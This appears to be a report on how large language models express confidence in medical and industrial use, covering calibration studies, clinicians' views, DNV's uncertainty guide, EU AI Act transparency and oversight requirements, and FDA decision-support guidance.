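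The choice of metric can also change which model scores better. For diagnosing blistering diseases of the mouth, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* gives Claude the better Brier score (0.047 against 0.056) and Gemini the better ECE (0.083 against 0.251). Claude's two figures can't have been computed from the same set of numbers, because a Brier score can't be lower than the square of the ECE, here 0.063. The Brier score was computed for each disease against all the others, while the ECE was presumably computed on the chosen diagnosis. The researchers warn clinicians not to treat high confidence as reassurance.

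Agreement between repeated answers doesn't guarantee that they are correct either. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports that o1, DeepSeek-R1 and other leading models of the time were overconfident, as measured by this agreement, on clinical problems where their accuracy was low.

### Why these tests don't identify sources

None of these evaluations reports why a model was uncertain about a particular answer. Boie and colleagues asked only for the score, and Bentegeac and colleagues told the models to add no comment, so those prompts left no room for a reason. Testoni and Calixto broke down their results by specialty and question type, which can show where scores are unreliable but not why the model was uncertain in a given case. They also tested prediction sets, which list the options needed to include the right answer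 90% of the time. These sets identify the competing answers, but a doctor would still have to work out why the model couldn't choose between them.

Exam questions are also poorly suited to studying sources of uncertainty. They usually include the necessary facts and have one right answer, so most errors come from missing knowledge or faulty reasoning. Semantic entropy may have done well on them because entropy tracks errors best when only one answer is right. The doctor's question about the antibiotic, by contrast, omits important facts about the patient and may have several good answers.

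*Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* proposes separate tests for different kinds of uncertainty. One would give a model a chest X-ray and ask it to diagnose a knee injury, to see whether it recognises that it lacks the relevant information. The researchers note that current robustness tests don't include the uncertain situations that doctors often face. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) may be an exception to the general neglect of explanation, because it addresses uncertainty and explanation together.

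### What doctors say about uncertainty

Direct evidence about what practitioners want from an uncertainty display is limited. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* is a closely related interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, but it covers language models in general, not confidence scores.

The trainees said language models could increase uncertainty as well as reduce it. A model might suggest so many diagnoses that a doctor would order too many tests. Vague prompts tended to make this worse, while specific questions produced more useful replies. One trainee worried that a leading question would confirm what the doctor already believed. When they were very unsure, the trainees still preferred to talk to experienced colleagues, whose judgment they generally trusted more.

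Unlike a percentage, a colleague can ask what the doctor has left out. The oncologist who wanted to know how much a patient smoked was similarly looking for a missing fact rather than a more precise score. But people's stated preferences are weak evidence about what would improve their decisions. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people found explanations more helpful than a bare number but did not make better use of the system's verdicts.

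### Advice for maritime, energy and industrial companies

DNV, a company that certifies the safety of ships and industrial equipment, published *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*. The guide is an example of current advice to engineers, though it doesn't survey their needs.

DNV distinguishes three sources of uncertainty, which its examples make clear:

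- A model trained on data up to 2023 might invent an answer about the 2025 emission standards for ships. DNV calls this content uncertainty, and it corresponds to a knowledge gap.
- An engineer might ask, "Is this pump operating safely?" without describing the operating conditions. DNV calls this contextual uncertainty, and it corresponds to input ambiguity.
- A model might recommend ultrasonic testing, magnetic flux leakage or visual inspection for finding corrosion in a pipeline, all of which can be valid. DNV attributes this variation to the model and its sampling. It corresponds to output variability, unless the right method depends on conditions the engineer didn't mention.

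In another example, a user asks what to do about a pig stuck in a pipe. In the oil and gas industry, a pig is a device that inspects pipelines, but a general-purpose model might give advice about an animal. If it did so in every sample, its uncertainty score would be low.

DNV groups the scoring methods by whether they need only the text of the answers, the token probabilities as well, or access to the whole model. It also cites research in which attackers altered a model's uncertainty scores without changing its answers, so a company can't detect such tampering by checking the answers alone.

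One method in the guide compares a small model with a larger one to identify the source of uncertainty. If the small model is uncertain and the larger one is confident, the small model probably lacks the relevant information. If both are uncertain, the question is probably ambiguous. The second inference can fail when both models lack the information, which seems likely for a question about one company's equipment. DNV cautions that such comparisons can mislead on questions unlike the training data.

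The guide suggests that companies using these scores send uncertain cases to human experts. It also calls for real-time monitoring, certification procedures and independent validation. DNV sells assurance services, so it has a commercial interest in independent validation, although the advice is sensible. The guide sets no minimum for calibration or discrimination and doesn't suggest that companies give a reason with each score.

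### Why harm would be hard to trace

There appears to be no published case in which investigators traced an injury or accident to an unexplained confidence score. Such harm could still have occurred without being identified, because the cause would be difficult to establish.

If a doctor follows a recommendation given with 90% confidence and the patient is harmed, the error doesn't prove that the score was misleading, since a well-calibrated system would still be wrong about one time in ten at that level. Investigators would need many similar cases to tell whether the system was badly calibrated.

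They would also have to show that the missing explanation made a difference. The doctor might have ignored the score, or reached the same decision without the system. Even if she relied on the score, nobody can observe what she would have done if the display had shown that the system had no data on the patient's kidney function. An incident report might reasonably give the cause as a wrong recommendation or an incomplete patient record and not mention the score.

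To study such cases, a hospital would have to record what the screen showed, which version of the model produced it and what the doctor did next.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Three of the EU AI Act's articles on high-risk AI systems are relevant to confidence scores. The table summarises the texts on the European Commission's *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 15* pages. A provider is a company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it.

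| Article | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Deployers must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the tested and expected accuracy, its metrics, and known circumstances that could affect it. "Where applicable", they must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. |
| 14, human oversight | As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. |
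| 15, accuracy | The system must have an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life. The instructions must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used. |

None of the three articles requires a confidence score or an explanation of one. They don't mention calibration, so a provider could declare that its system is right 89% of the time without reporting how well its confidence scores identify the other 11%. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and other performance metrics, which could include calibration.

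If a system displays a confidence score, the score is arguably part of the output that deployers must be able to interpret, and the provider would then have to state what the number means. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, a sentence of instructions could have kept participants from misreading the 31% certainty for the windmill claim, but it would not have explained why the system was uncertain.

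The requirement to describe explanatory capabilities comes closest to a demand for reasons. But it applies only "where applicable", concerns the output in general, and obliges the provider only to describe what the system can already do, without adding a new capability.

Such general wording is hard to avoid in a law that covers so many kinds of system. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that the variety of techniques and uses makes it difficult to derive criteria that are both general and useful, and proposes common categories of information for the whole Act. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal questions raised by the Act's reference to automation bias.

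These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives employment, education and migration as examples. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, the requirements will apply from 2 August 2028.

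Medical devices fall into the later group. According to MedTech Europe's *AI act deal lands* (2026), the industry had asked for medical technology to follow only its own sector's rules, but lawmakers kept it under the high-risk requirements. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would exempt medical devices from those requirements while keeping them within the scope of the Act, although the Commission could impose specific requirements later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026).

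### What the FDA recommends

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which programs for health professionals don't count as devices. To fall outside the definition, a program must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as records and guidelines, and it must support a professional's decision without replacing her judgment. It must also let her review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

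For this last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical validation studies. It also recommends that the output include relevant facts about the patient and other "knowns/unknowns", such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input data.

The guidance doesn't mention giving reasons for a confidence score, but the list of unknowns would often include one. In the antibiotic case, the software would list pregnancy, allergies and kidney function as unknown. The doctor would then know what to ask, whether or not those gaps were the reason for the model's 70% confidence score.

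A summary of performance isn't enough to meet the criterion. One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and reports its overall performance. The FDA would still treat it as a device, partly because the doctor can't see which variables most influenced the recommendation.

The FDA treats software that fails the criterion as a device, which can bring requirements such as review before sale. This guidance doesn't specify what evidence the agency would then need about the software's accuracy or its confidence scores. The guidance isn't legally binding, and developers may show the basis for the software's recommendations in other ways.

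Software that advises professionals on urgent decisions, such as those about stroke or sepsis, is still a device even if it explains its advice well. The FDA considers that a professional won't have time to review the basis for the advice, and that automation bias is stronger under time pressure. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical. Software that advises patients directly is also a device, even if it gives the same information as a program for doctors.

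### The case for validation and monitoring

Many people argue that a hospital should ask for proof that a confidence score works rather than an explanation of it. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they help. By the same reasoning, if reviewing the 28% of answers with the lowest token probabilities reveals 87% of the errors, the hospital can use that result without learning why each answer's probabilities were low.

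Validation also tests the result patients care about. A written reason can be plausible but false, and the experiments with people found little sign that reasons improved decisions. A doctor making an urgent decision may not have time to read a written reason.

However, the hospital has to validate the score on its own questions. Neither the Indian nor the American examination can show how a score will perform on the incomplete questions that doctors type during a busy clinic. Pooled results can also hide poor calibration in one specialty, so Boie and colleagues recommend reporting calibration separately for each.

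Checking whether confidence scores are accurate takes many answers. Suppose doctors review 100 answers that a system gave with 90% confidence. About 10 should be wrong, give or take 3. Twenty errors would be a clear warning, but thirteen could easily be due to chance, so the doctors could detect a fall in accuracy to 80% but not to 87%. Repeating the review for 20 specialties would take 2,000 answers, and the hospital would have to start again whenever the supplier changed the model. In many cases, nobody will learn the right answer. If a patient recovers on the antibiotic nitrofurantoin, the record doesn't show whether another drug would have been better.

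Monitoring can show that a score has become less reliable, but the hospital has to find out why. Doctors may be leaving more facts out of their questions than before, or local bacteria may have become resistant to a drug that the model still recommends. The first problem requires a better form, and the second requires newer guidelines. Staff can find the cause by reading a sample of the wrong answers, as the developer did with her 100 errors.

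Some reasons for doubt are also easy to validate. For example, ordinary software can compare a patient's record with a list of the facts needed to choose an antibiotic and report that the pregnancy status is missing. The software doesn't need access to the model's internal computation, and the hospital can test it by deleting entries from sample records and counting how many of the missing entries it reports.
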